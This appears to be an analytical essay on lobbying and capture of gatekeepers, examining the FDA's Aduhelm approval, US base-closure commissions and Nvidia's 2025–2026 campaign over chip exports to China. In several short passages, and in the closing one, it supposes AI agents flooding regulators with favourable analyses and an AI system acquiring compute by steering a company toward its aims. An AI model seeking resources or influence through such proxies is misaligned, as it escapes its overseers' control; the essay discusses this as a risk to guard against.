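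FDA statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 one of them concluded that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence that the drug worked, and from about October the group stopped inviting the statisticians.

The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA normally sends advisers its own assessment alongside the company's, and only its cancer office had used joint documents before, nine times. FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had written for its own section into the company's. The statisticians learned of the document when they received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's internal review, which followed a complaint by the consumer group Public Citizen (2020), found that the document gave too little weight to the statisticians' doubts and that a joint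 document was the wrong choice when the agency's staff disagreed.

Murray had pestered Kelsey too, so frequent contact can't be the whole problem. But Kelsey asked Merrell for evidence and then judged it with colleagues who had played no part in producing it. The working group instead joined the company in trying to explain why two nearly identical trials had given different results. One possible explanation was that many ENGAGE patients had received too little of the drug, and those who had at least 14 high doses did seem to do better. But analysts who choose a group after seeing the results could have chosen many others, and patients who get through 14 infusions may differ from the rest in other ways. A reviewer who helped the company find an explanation is badly placed to ask how many others it tried first, and that reviewer's agreement adds little to the company's own opinion.

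Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour for an ally fits this case rather well. Dunn already thought that EMERGE might be "a home run", and Biogen gave his office data and analysis that helped it make the argument. An AI agent could offer a regulator far more help of this kind, with a new analysis for every doubt, and an office short of statisticians would be tempted to accept. The regulator could check the work with its own AI systems, but they would need to start from the raw data to avoid inheriting the applicant's choices.

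### The vote and the approval

Eleven outside advisers met on 6 November 2020. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reports that five of them said there was strong evidence that Aduhelm affected the underlying disease, and six were uncertain. The last question was whether EMERGE, the favourable trial, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and ten said no and one was uncertain. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* describes a sense in the meeting that Biogen was not the only one promoting that trial.

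In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. Within three weeks the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, with plaque reduction as the surrogate endpoint. Dunn had told the advisers in November that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and the agency had written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using it that way. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June without giving the advisers or the council a chance to consider this new basis for approval.

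Cavazzoni, the head of the agency's drug centre, defended the approval in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. She accepted that the data left doubts about whether patients benefited, but said that accelerated approval was meant for serious diseases where such doubts remained. She said that the drug clearly reduced plaques, that less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline, and that Biogen would have to run another trial to confirm this. Dunn (2021) told the advisers' chairman much the same in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, adding that patients, families and doctors would decide whether to use the drug.

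The agency later told the House committees that it had also drawn on trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of those results hadn't been available when the advisers met. Its internal review found the early contacts with Biogen unusual but appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. The heads of the agency's cancer and biologics centres, both outside Dunn's office, supported the approval, but the head of biostatistics thought the evidence didn't justify approval of any kind.

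Later evidence has supported the agency's case a little. In a large trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27 per cent, and the FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. But gantenerumab, another antibody, cleared about as much plaque and still failed in its trials, as Aduhelm had in ENGAGE. Removing plaques may be necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

### Was it capture?

Three of the advisers resigned within days. That week The American Conservative's *The Regulatory Capture of the FDA* argued that drug companies depend on their connections with the agency, and cited the stopped trials, the statistician's objections and the advisers' vote. These events are good reasons to think the FDA made a mistake, but they don't show that Biogen caused it or that it was part of a repeated shift, both of which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

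The FDA certainly shifted its position, since it accepted a measurement that its own guidance had rejected. Biogen also meant to influence the agency, and one of its internal documents called for a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". Still, this was one drug, and officials seem to have wanted to approve it for their own reasons. The label's history supports this reading. Biogen had tested Aduhelm only on people with early disease, and its staff worried that the company would lose credibility if it promoted the drug for all Alzheimer's patients. The FDA suggested a label that covered them all anyway, and Biogen decided not to push back. The agency narrowed the label a month after approval, when doctors complained. A captured agency would be more likely to give a company what it asks for than to offer it a label that worries the company's own staff.

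Daniel Carpenter had earlier given a different explanation of the FDA's behaviour in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency. He argues that its power rests on its reputation with several audiences. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public trusts the agency because people believe it has kept them safe. An agency that depends on this belief has good reason to be cautious, since a harmful drug does visible damage, while people harmed by a delayed approval seldom know it. Kelsey's refusal greatly strengthened that reputation. President Kennedy gave her a medal for it, and the FDA now presents an award in her name.

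Aduhelm complicates this account, because the FDA couldn't protect its reputation with every audience by saying no. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and the agency had approved no new kind of drug for it since 2003. Patient groups pressed hard for approval, as Medical Xpress' *Three FDA advisers quit over agency approval of aduhelm* (2021) reports. Biogen's marketing plans included outreach to such groups, so their pressure may not have been wholly independent, though the Alzheimer's Association also campaigned for a lower price. Kelsey had faced no similar pressure from patients, because few people were desperate for another sleeping pill. An official might have approved Aduhelm to protect the agency's standing with patients, even though refusing it would have better protected its standing with scientists.

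That flexibility also weakens the account, since a concern for reputation could explain either decision. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises it as history but finds it less useful for understanding "what makes regulators tick".

Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that Aduhelm had won approval through "a concerted behind-the-scenes effort" that damaged the FDA's reputation for fair procedure. He relied on a report by the news site STAT that Dunn and Biogen had agreed early on to focus on plaques as a surrogate endpoint. The House committees, which had access to internal documents, later gave a different account. Accelerated approval came up as an option in June 2019, but the agency doesn't seem to have considered it seriously until April 2021. If so, officials spent nearly two years trying to justify an ordinary approval and changed course when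 they couldn't. This looks more like an office that had become convinced, with Biogen's help, that the drug deserved approval and then looked for a way to grant it than like regulatory capture.

### Medicare says no

Approval allowed Biogen to sell Aduhelm, but the company still needed insurers to pay for it and hospitals to offer it. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year and expected more than 85 per cent of patients to be covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in a single year. Several large hospital systems, including the Cleveland Clinic, declined to offer the drug, and private insurers and the health service for military veterans balked at covering it. Biogen halved the price from January 2022. It had hoped for up to $18 billion a year at the drug's peak, but earned $3 million from it in 2021.

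In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in approved studies. Within weeks, Biogen closed most of its sales operation for the drug. In January 2024 the company announced that it was abandoning Aduhelm and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

Medicare had some advantages over the FDA as a judge of this drug. Its staff had not spent a year analysing the data with Biogen. The law required them to decide a different question, whether the treatment was reasonable and necessary for Medicare's patients, and they could form their own view because the trial results and the advisers' vote were public. Medicare also had to pay for the drug, and had already raised its monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 in anticipation of the cost. A payer protecting its budget may also reject drugs that work, so it wouldn't be a good replacement for the FDA, but Biogen had to convince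 both agencies.

Supporters of the drug tried to persuade Medicare to defer to the FDA. *A review of public comments*, a study of comments sent to Medicare about the decision, quotes one commenter as saying that anything the FDA approves "has already been carefully considered". If Medicare had accepted that argument, it would have repeated the FDA's mistake. Instead, it limited coverage for all antibodies of this type with accelerated approval and offered wider coverage to any that won full approval. This restored much of the burden of proof that the FDA had relaxed.

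In December 2022, on the day the committees released their report, President Biden signed a law reforming accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirming trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can withdraw the drug more quickly if the trial fails. It had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish its confirming trial of Aduhelm. The law mostly covers how companies must confirm a drug's benefit, and still lets the FDA analyse an applicant's data together with the applicant. The FDA's internal review had recommended that the agency use joint briefing documents only when its staff agree, and keep notes of informal contacts, even if only in a bulleted email. In August 2022 the FDA told the committees that it was still working on both recommendations.

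## American military base closures: a procedure built to resist lobbying

Unlike a drug company, which needs a regulator to grant it something new, a town with a military base only needs the government to leave things as they are. For more than a decade after 1977, the Pentagon had more bases than it could use but failed to close a single major one. In 1988 Congress gave up the choice of which bases to close. Five rounds of closures, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, shut 121 major bases, according to *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*. Congress designed the new procedure to withstand lobbying, much of it by its own members.

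### Why no major base could close

Until the 1970s the Pentagon closed bases much as it liked, and members of Congress suspected it of rewarding friends and punishing enemies. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer, in the Cato Institute's *The Limits of Delegation* (1999), repeats a story that Sam Rayburn, the longtime House Speaker, told new members not to seek a base because having one would put them at the Pentagon's mercy. The suspicion had some basis, since when Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, the defence secretary offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat.

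In 1977 Congress required the Pentagon to announce any large closure with its annual budget request, and to assess its effects on the budget, the local economy, the environment and military strategy. Opponents could challenge these assessments in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains. Congress also forbade studies of possible closures and refused to fund particular closures.

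By the late 1980s most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases. But closing one saved each taxpayer very little and might eliminate thousands of jobs in the local district. The district's member therefore fought hard against the closure, and other members with bases helped, expecting the same help later. Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City, which the army had set up in 1862 to guard telegraph and stagecoach routes, survived an attempt to close it under President Carter. In 1965 the navy tried to shut a dairy farm that had supplied its academy since a typhoid outbreak before the First World War. Congress passed a law to stop it, and lifted the ban only in 1998.

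Towns often recovered from closures better than residents had feared. The research organisation RAND studied several Californian communities in 1996 and found the damage much milder than forecast. But this did little to reassure members of Congress who faced an election within two years.

### How the procedure worked

Representative Dick Armey proposed in 1987 that an independent commission should choose the bases. Congress adopted a version of this in October 1988 and revised it two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* describes the revised procedure, which Congress used for the next three rounds and, with some changes, in 2005:

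1. The Pentagon published its criteria for choosing bases, and Congress could reject them. Military value came first, followed by costs and savings and the effects on local communities and the environment.
2. The defence secretary sent the commission a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually meant shrinking them or moving units elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the reasoning.
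3. The commission held public hearings, visited bases and could add or remove names. The president nominated its eight members (nine in 2005) after consulting congressional leaders, and the Senate confirmed them.
4. The president approved the whole list or sent it back. If he also refused the revised list, the round ended.
5. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. Nobody could amend it. The Pentagon then had about six years to finish.

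Since the president had just approved the list, he would probably have vetoed such a resolution, and opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him.

The 1988 round gave the executive branch more control over who sat on the commission. The defence secretary appointed all twelve members, and they drew up the list themselves instead of reviewing one from the Pentagon. They recommended closing or realigning 145 bases, and some members of Congress complained of partisanship. In January 1990 a new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, issued another list without any commission. Democrats calculated that 98 per cent of the job losses would fall in their districts, and Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the list. The law Congress passed that November scheduled the new rounds in years without federal elections and allowed at most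 a third of the commission's staff to be on loan from the Pentagon.

Cheney sent his next list to a commission in April 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Not Playing Politics in Base Closings, Cheney Tells Panel* reported that about 70 per cent of the job losses would fall in Democratic districts. That was not far above the Democrats' share of House seats, which was roughly three-fifths, and Aspin said the list looked fair at first glance. Cheney may have chosen more carefully because he knew outsiders would check his reasons.

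### What local campaigns achieved

Local campaigners had their best chance with the commission, which could still change individual entries on the closure list. In 1991 it kept open four bases that the Pentagon wanted to close, and realigned two others instead of closing them. In 1995 it spared an air force laboratory in New York State, but it also voted to close two huge aircraft maintenance depots, Kelly in Texas and McClellan in California, that the air force wanted to keep. Local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the 1995 round, according to Mayer. At least $230,000 went on defending the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, which closed anyway. Where a base survived, it is hard to say whether the campaign saved it or the commission would have kept it on the merits.

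The armed services supplied the data, which gave them an advantage over the towns. The services resisted mergers that would have moved work to another service's base. In 1991 GAO couldn't check the navy's ranking of its own bases, because the navy had kept too few records.

Once the list was final, lobbying achieved very little. The House voted 364 to 60 against rejecting the 1991 list, and only 75 members voted to reject the 1995 list. Frank Tejeda, whose district was losing Kelly Air Force Base, told colleagues he was probably engaged in "a primal scream". The procedure let members like him satisfy their voters by protesting, without stopping the closures. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia shipyard went to court instead, and in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the choice of bases.

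In 1995, President Clinton partly avoided the effect of a closure list that included air force depots in California and Texas. The two depots employed about 23,000 civilians, and both states would matter greatly in the next year's election. Clinton could save the depots only by rejecting every other closure too, so he approved the list and announced that private contractors would do much of the work at the same sites. Members of Congress from states with competing depots then forced the air force to open the work to bids, and a government depot in Utah, bidding with Boeing, won the work of McClellan, the California depot.

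Towns could also lobby over what happened to a base after it closed. Congress let the Pentagon hand over land cheaply or for free if doing so would create jobs, and between 1990 and about 1994 the Pentagon's forecast of income from land sales fell from $4.1 billion to $1.2 billion. *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment* argues that researchers have neglected this stage, when officials have favours to give and local interests have reason to compete for them.

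### Did powerful members' bases survive?

Before there were base-closure commissions, bases with no local member of Congress on the military committees were more than twice as likely to close as the others, after allowing for size. In *The impact of political factors on military base closures*, Beaulier, Hall and Lynch (2011) tested whether traditional political influences helped explain which bases were closed or realigned in the 2005 commission round, and found no evidence that they did.

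*Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures* (Kriner and Reeves, 2015), however, found signs that presidents use base closures to favour both places that could help them win elections and places that already support their party. Kriner and Reeves treat closures as something presidents can do alone, which describes the Pentagon's part in the procedure better than the commission's. Both findings could be right if administrations show favouritism when they draw up a list and commissions undo enough of that favouritism.

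The 2005 result is encouraging but not conclusive. That round closed only about two dozen major bases, and a mild bias might not show up in so few cases.

### Costs, and no sixth round

The Pentagon credits the five rounds with saving $12 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that GAO doubts this figure and that the Pentagon has admitted its records for it are incomplete. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, puts the figure at $13.8 billion after adjusting for inflation and clean-up costs. The rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. Even if the rounds saved only $6 billion a year, they would recover that cost in about eleven years.

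Most of the overrun came from 2005, when the Pentagon used the round to reorganise its forces as well as to save money. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) compares the commission's estimates with the later figures:

| | Commission's estimate, 2005 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Yearly saving | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Net value over 20 years | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |

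Inflation accounts for about $3 billion of the extra cost. Much of the rest went on new buildings, because the Pentagon had told the commission that the bases receiving extra staff had enough room and that their buildings were in good condition. The commission challenged some of the Pentagon's figures and called its forecast of savings "vastly overestimated", but it had about four months and depended on the Pentagon for most of its information. An AI agent that helped prepare the Pentagon's cost estimates could have had more influence on the list than one that wrote thousands of letters for worried towns.

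Congress has not authorised another round since. It had already refused three requests between 1997 and 1999, partly out of anger over Kelly and McClellan. The Pentagon asked again with each budget from 2013 to 2018. Congress declined every time and regularly banned spending even on planning a round. Protecting local jobs was one motive, but members also had reason to doubt the Pentagon's case. In 2017 the Pentagon claimed that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found its method too weak to support a reasonable estimate. In 2018 Congress allowed governors to volunteer bases in their own states for closure, but none had done so by April 2019.

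The Pentagon has also tried other approaches. In August 2026 it asked Congress for permission to sell property and lease some of it back (Bennet, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*, 2026). Members of the House were meanwhile trying to stop it from closing or cutting back military hospitals and clinics (Kime, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*, 2026). By October the Pentagon was inviting states to compete for a new base, the first in the country since the 1980s (Federal News Network, *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’*, 2026).

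### What would work for other decisions

Published criteria would help almost any gatekeeper by limiting which arguments count, but they don't guarantee a good decision. In 2005 the criteria ranked military value above savings, so a proposal could satisfy them and still lose money. The commission knowingly approved 30 such proposals, and by 2012 GAO expected 75 of the 182 approved proposals to cost more than they saved over twenty years.

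Other fields could also use temporary commissions. The base-closure commission didn't last long enough for lobbyists to spend years cultivating its members, which makes the lasting shift that Carpenter and Moss call capture much less likely. But its members also had little time to learn, and witnesses in 1991 complained that the commission lacked the time and independent expertise to check the Pentagon's work. The members' knowledge remained useful to lobbyists after the commission dissolved, and some towns have hired former commissioners to help protect their bases.

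Making closure the default took away the usual advantage of defending the status quo in Congress, so a town could no longer save its base by blocking one bill. When an AI agent asks for money or chips, the equivalent protection is to refuse by default, as in drug approval since 1962.

The single vote on the whole list depends much more on the subject being closures. Each list hurt a minority of districts and saved money for every district, so most members had a reason to pass it intact. A single vote on a bundle of favours can instead help lobbying, because each favour added can bring another supporter. The 2004 tax holiday became law in such a bundle. Most gatekeepers also judge one application at a time, so they have no list to vote on.

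The procedure required a legislature willing to bind itself. Mayer argues that Congress gives away so much power only on a narrow question where members already agree about the goal. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has presented the base commission as a model for spending cuts, but similar proposals for Medicare, farm offices and railway stations had produced little by the time Mayer wrote. Congress tried to bind itself on the budget in the 1980s, with automatic cuts if it missed its deficit targets. When the cuts came due, it postponed the targets, then left some programmes out of the calculation, and finally raised the targets.

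## Nvidia's licences for China: persuading the government that controls chips

Although Congress designed its base-closure procedure so that nobody could save a base by winning over one politician, it left exports of AI chips largely to the president and a handful of officials. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI systems run on, has been trying since early 2025 to persuade them to let it sell to China. By November 2026 the government had changed course four times, twice in Nvidia's favour.

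### How export licences work

An export licence lets a company send a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which products need one. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review applications. If they can't agree with BIS, the dispute moves up through committees of senior officials and can reach the president. A company that needs a licence can't ship until it gets one.

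BIS has a lot of freedom within that system. It can announce that it will normally refuse a certain kind of application, or that it will judge each one on its merits. A company gains far more from changing that policy than from winning one licence. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. The law keeps applications confidential, so outsiders rarely know who has asked for what.

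Since October 2022 BIS has used these powers to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as growing over the long run, though "in fits and starts". BIS's main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. From 2023 any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below that threshold. The chip can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16, or 2,368.

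Nvidia's published specifications give these figures for the chips in dispute:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 8 |

The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster. Training a model depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while answering users' questions depends more on how fast it reads its memory. The H20's score therefore understated how useful it was for answering questions.

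### Meetings with the president

In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had afterwards shelved a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. But on the same day the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion.

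Huang met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said it was applying for licences and that officials had assured it that they would grant them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek, according to Wccftech.

In August the government asked for a share of the revenue. Trump told reporters that he had wanted 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got the same terms for one of its chips. This wasn't bribery, because the money was meant for the Treasury and not for any official. But it gave the government a financial reason to approve sales it had blocked on security grounds four months earlier. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no rule requiring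 the payment.

Nvidia sold few H20s anyway. Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October.

On 8 December, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent. In January 2026, a BIS rule moved such chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Chinese buyers had to have procedures for screening their customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China could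 import no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and none for military use.

### Approvals, refusals and a reversal

Few chips reached China even after the US approved the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His office doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three unnamed people who said he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

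Beijing was holding the chips back. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing began to admit H200s in August, starting with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

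The position changed again within eight days in November:

- On 12 November Huang resigned, as PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes this partly to a relationship with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips.
- On 15 November BIS announced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries.
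- On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop selling the H200 in China.
- On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's licensing records.

The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year, many times what the company had earned from licensed sales to China.

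BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom say this about their own rules, and the statement suggests that a company that had persuaded Kessler's office still had to persuade other offices.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that, under the earlier policy, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some of the approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The approval rate is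 a poor guide to how strict the reviewers were, because companies that expect to get a fraction of what they request may ask for more.

### What each side argued

Huang argued that export controls hurt the United States, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His reasoning was that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips stay dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research, while those who can't will buy from Huawei and other Chinese firms and help them improve faster. He also said that China's military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply.

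In *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that small leads in AI would grow into large ones because AI helps to improve AI. The expert witnesses at that hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, but warned that more American chips would greatly help its AI developers and military. In April 2026, after the CIA and other agencies gave them a classified briefing that the public can't check, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the controls had strengthened America's lead, and that China was getting round them through smuggling and remote access.

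Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This is some evidence for Huang's premise that buying Nvidia's chips makes China dependent, but it undermines his remedy, since Washington can't create dependence with chips that Beijing won't let in. Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's computing power. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. That counts against the idea that Chinese chips are already good enough, and shows that Chinese companies can get around the controls.

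### How far persuasion explains the result

The dates suggest that Huang's meetings mattered, since a decision he wanted followed two of the three within days. But the US and China were also negotiating over trade at the time. In April 2025 China had begun restricting exports of rare earths, the metals in the magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In June the two governments agreed to ease some restrictions on each other. When the H20 decision came in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the administration had put it in the trade deal "with the magnets". The H200 decision came less than six weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed on a truce in South Korea.

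Trump also had his own aims. He likes visible deals, and both decisions included money for the government. Taking 25 per cent of the third-quarter sales alone would have brought in about $600 million.

Huang's failures are more informative than his successes, because his access hardly varied. The dinner in April 2025 didn't prevent the licence requirement. That autumn he wanted to sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, and Trump considered it before his meeting with Xi. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, opposed the sale, and Trump did not approve it. Huang made the same arguments for both chips but won approval only for the H200. The two cases differed in how much the chip would help China and how many of the president's advisers objected. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang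 got his job back in late November 2026 after Trump vouched for him, yet the new export rule stayed in force.

Persuasion probably had the most influence on which concession the government made. The trade talks gave Trump a reason to offer China something, and Huang had spent months arguing that selling it chips would do America little harm, or would even benefit it. Multinationals did much the same in 2004, when a trade dispute forced Congress to pass a tax bill and they lobbied for it to include a tax holiday. AMD had no comparable relationship with the president but got the same terms as Nvidia, much as companies that never lobbied shared in the tax holiday.

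### Leaving it to officials or fixing it in law

When a few officials have wide discretion, a company knows whom to persuade and needs to succeed only once. In response, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, days after the H200 announcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would treat chips at least as capable as the H20 similarly to weapons and require officials to notify Congress before approving sales to hostile countries.

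The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). So did many of Trump's supporters, who thought it undermined his authority. The committee still approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In July its sponsors got it added to the annual defence bill along with two other measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so opponents now had to get the chip measures removed.

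*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the measures. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the former congressman Tiahrt argued that adding them to the NDAA, the annual defence bill, would harm the American chip industry. The same approach had worked in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill.

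It looks much less likely to work this time. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. His was the last approval that the negotiators needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they had agreed by the next day, before either chamber had voted on the final bill:

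- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

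At a Senate hearing that day, Jim Banks, the Republican behind the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. The figure is hard to check because lobbying reports don't break out spending by bill. Banks also said Huang now claimed to support the legislation.

Of the AI Overwatch Act's two main parts, the Blackwell ban would protect against persuasion far better than the 30-day review. The ban would take the decision away from officials until it expires. Under the review, officials would still decide, and a licence would go ahead if Congress did nothing, just as a new drug could go on sale in 1960 if its reviewer missed the deadline. If blocking a licence takes a joint resolution, as blocking an arms sale does, the president could also veto the resolution. Congress passed resolutions against arms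 sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019 but couldn't override Trump's vetoes.

Fixed rules have weaknesses too. The H20 existed only because Nvidia could read the 2023 limits and design a chip to fit under them. Officials stopped it with a letter, and Congress could hardly have reacted so fast. Companies also lobby over the text of a law. The Blackwell ban shrank from two years to 18 months between January and December. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require it to get American permission.

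### How much influence AI companies have

Nvidia is one company with unusually direct access to the president, but two studies have looked at the influence of AI companies more widely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider at all), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are opinions from a small group, collected before the Trump administration took office, and they are more useful for identifying methods to look for than for judging how well any of them works.

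*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of influencing regulation into 27 mechanisms in five categories, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were efforts to shape the public debate and the accepted facts, and efforts to avoid or break existing laws. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or goes against the national interest.

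Birhane and colleagues' method can't establish that the problem is an emergency, as they call it. They count reports of influence in news articles, which over-represent scandals, and the count doesn't show whether the influence changed a rule. Avoiding antitrust or copyright law may be serious, but it need not involve persuading a regulator. Appeals to the national interest are also hard to treat as a sign of capture in the case of chips, since Huang and Mast both made them. Chip policy doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test either, because the test requires a lasting shift and the policy moved in Nvidia's favour in 2025 and back within a year.

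Regulators would write worse rules if they refused to talk to Nvidia, which knows more than BIS does about what its chips can do, who buys them and how a tracking system might work. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. But a company can choose which facts to supply, even if they are all accurate. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society so that officials have somebody else to ask. The January rule provided a little of this outside expertise through independent laboratory tests, though these could verify only how a chip performed, not whether selling it was wise.

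### Companies as proxies for compute

Nvidia's campaign won permission for AI developers to get compute, whether or not it was good for the United States. American developers also lobby over compute. Anthropic, for example, has publicly supported tighter chip controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. An AI system seeking more compute might therefore not need to approach an official, because it could advise a company that already wanted the same thing.

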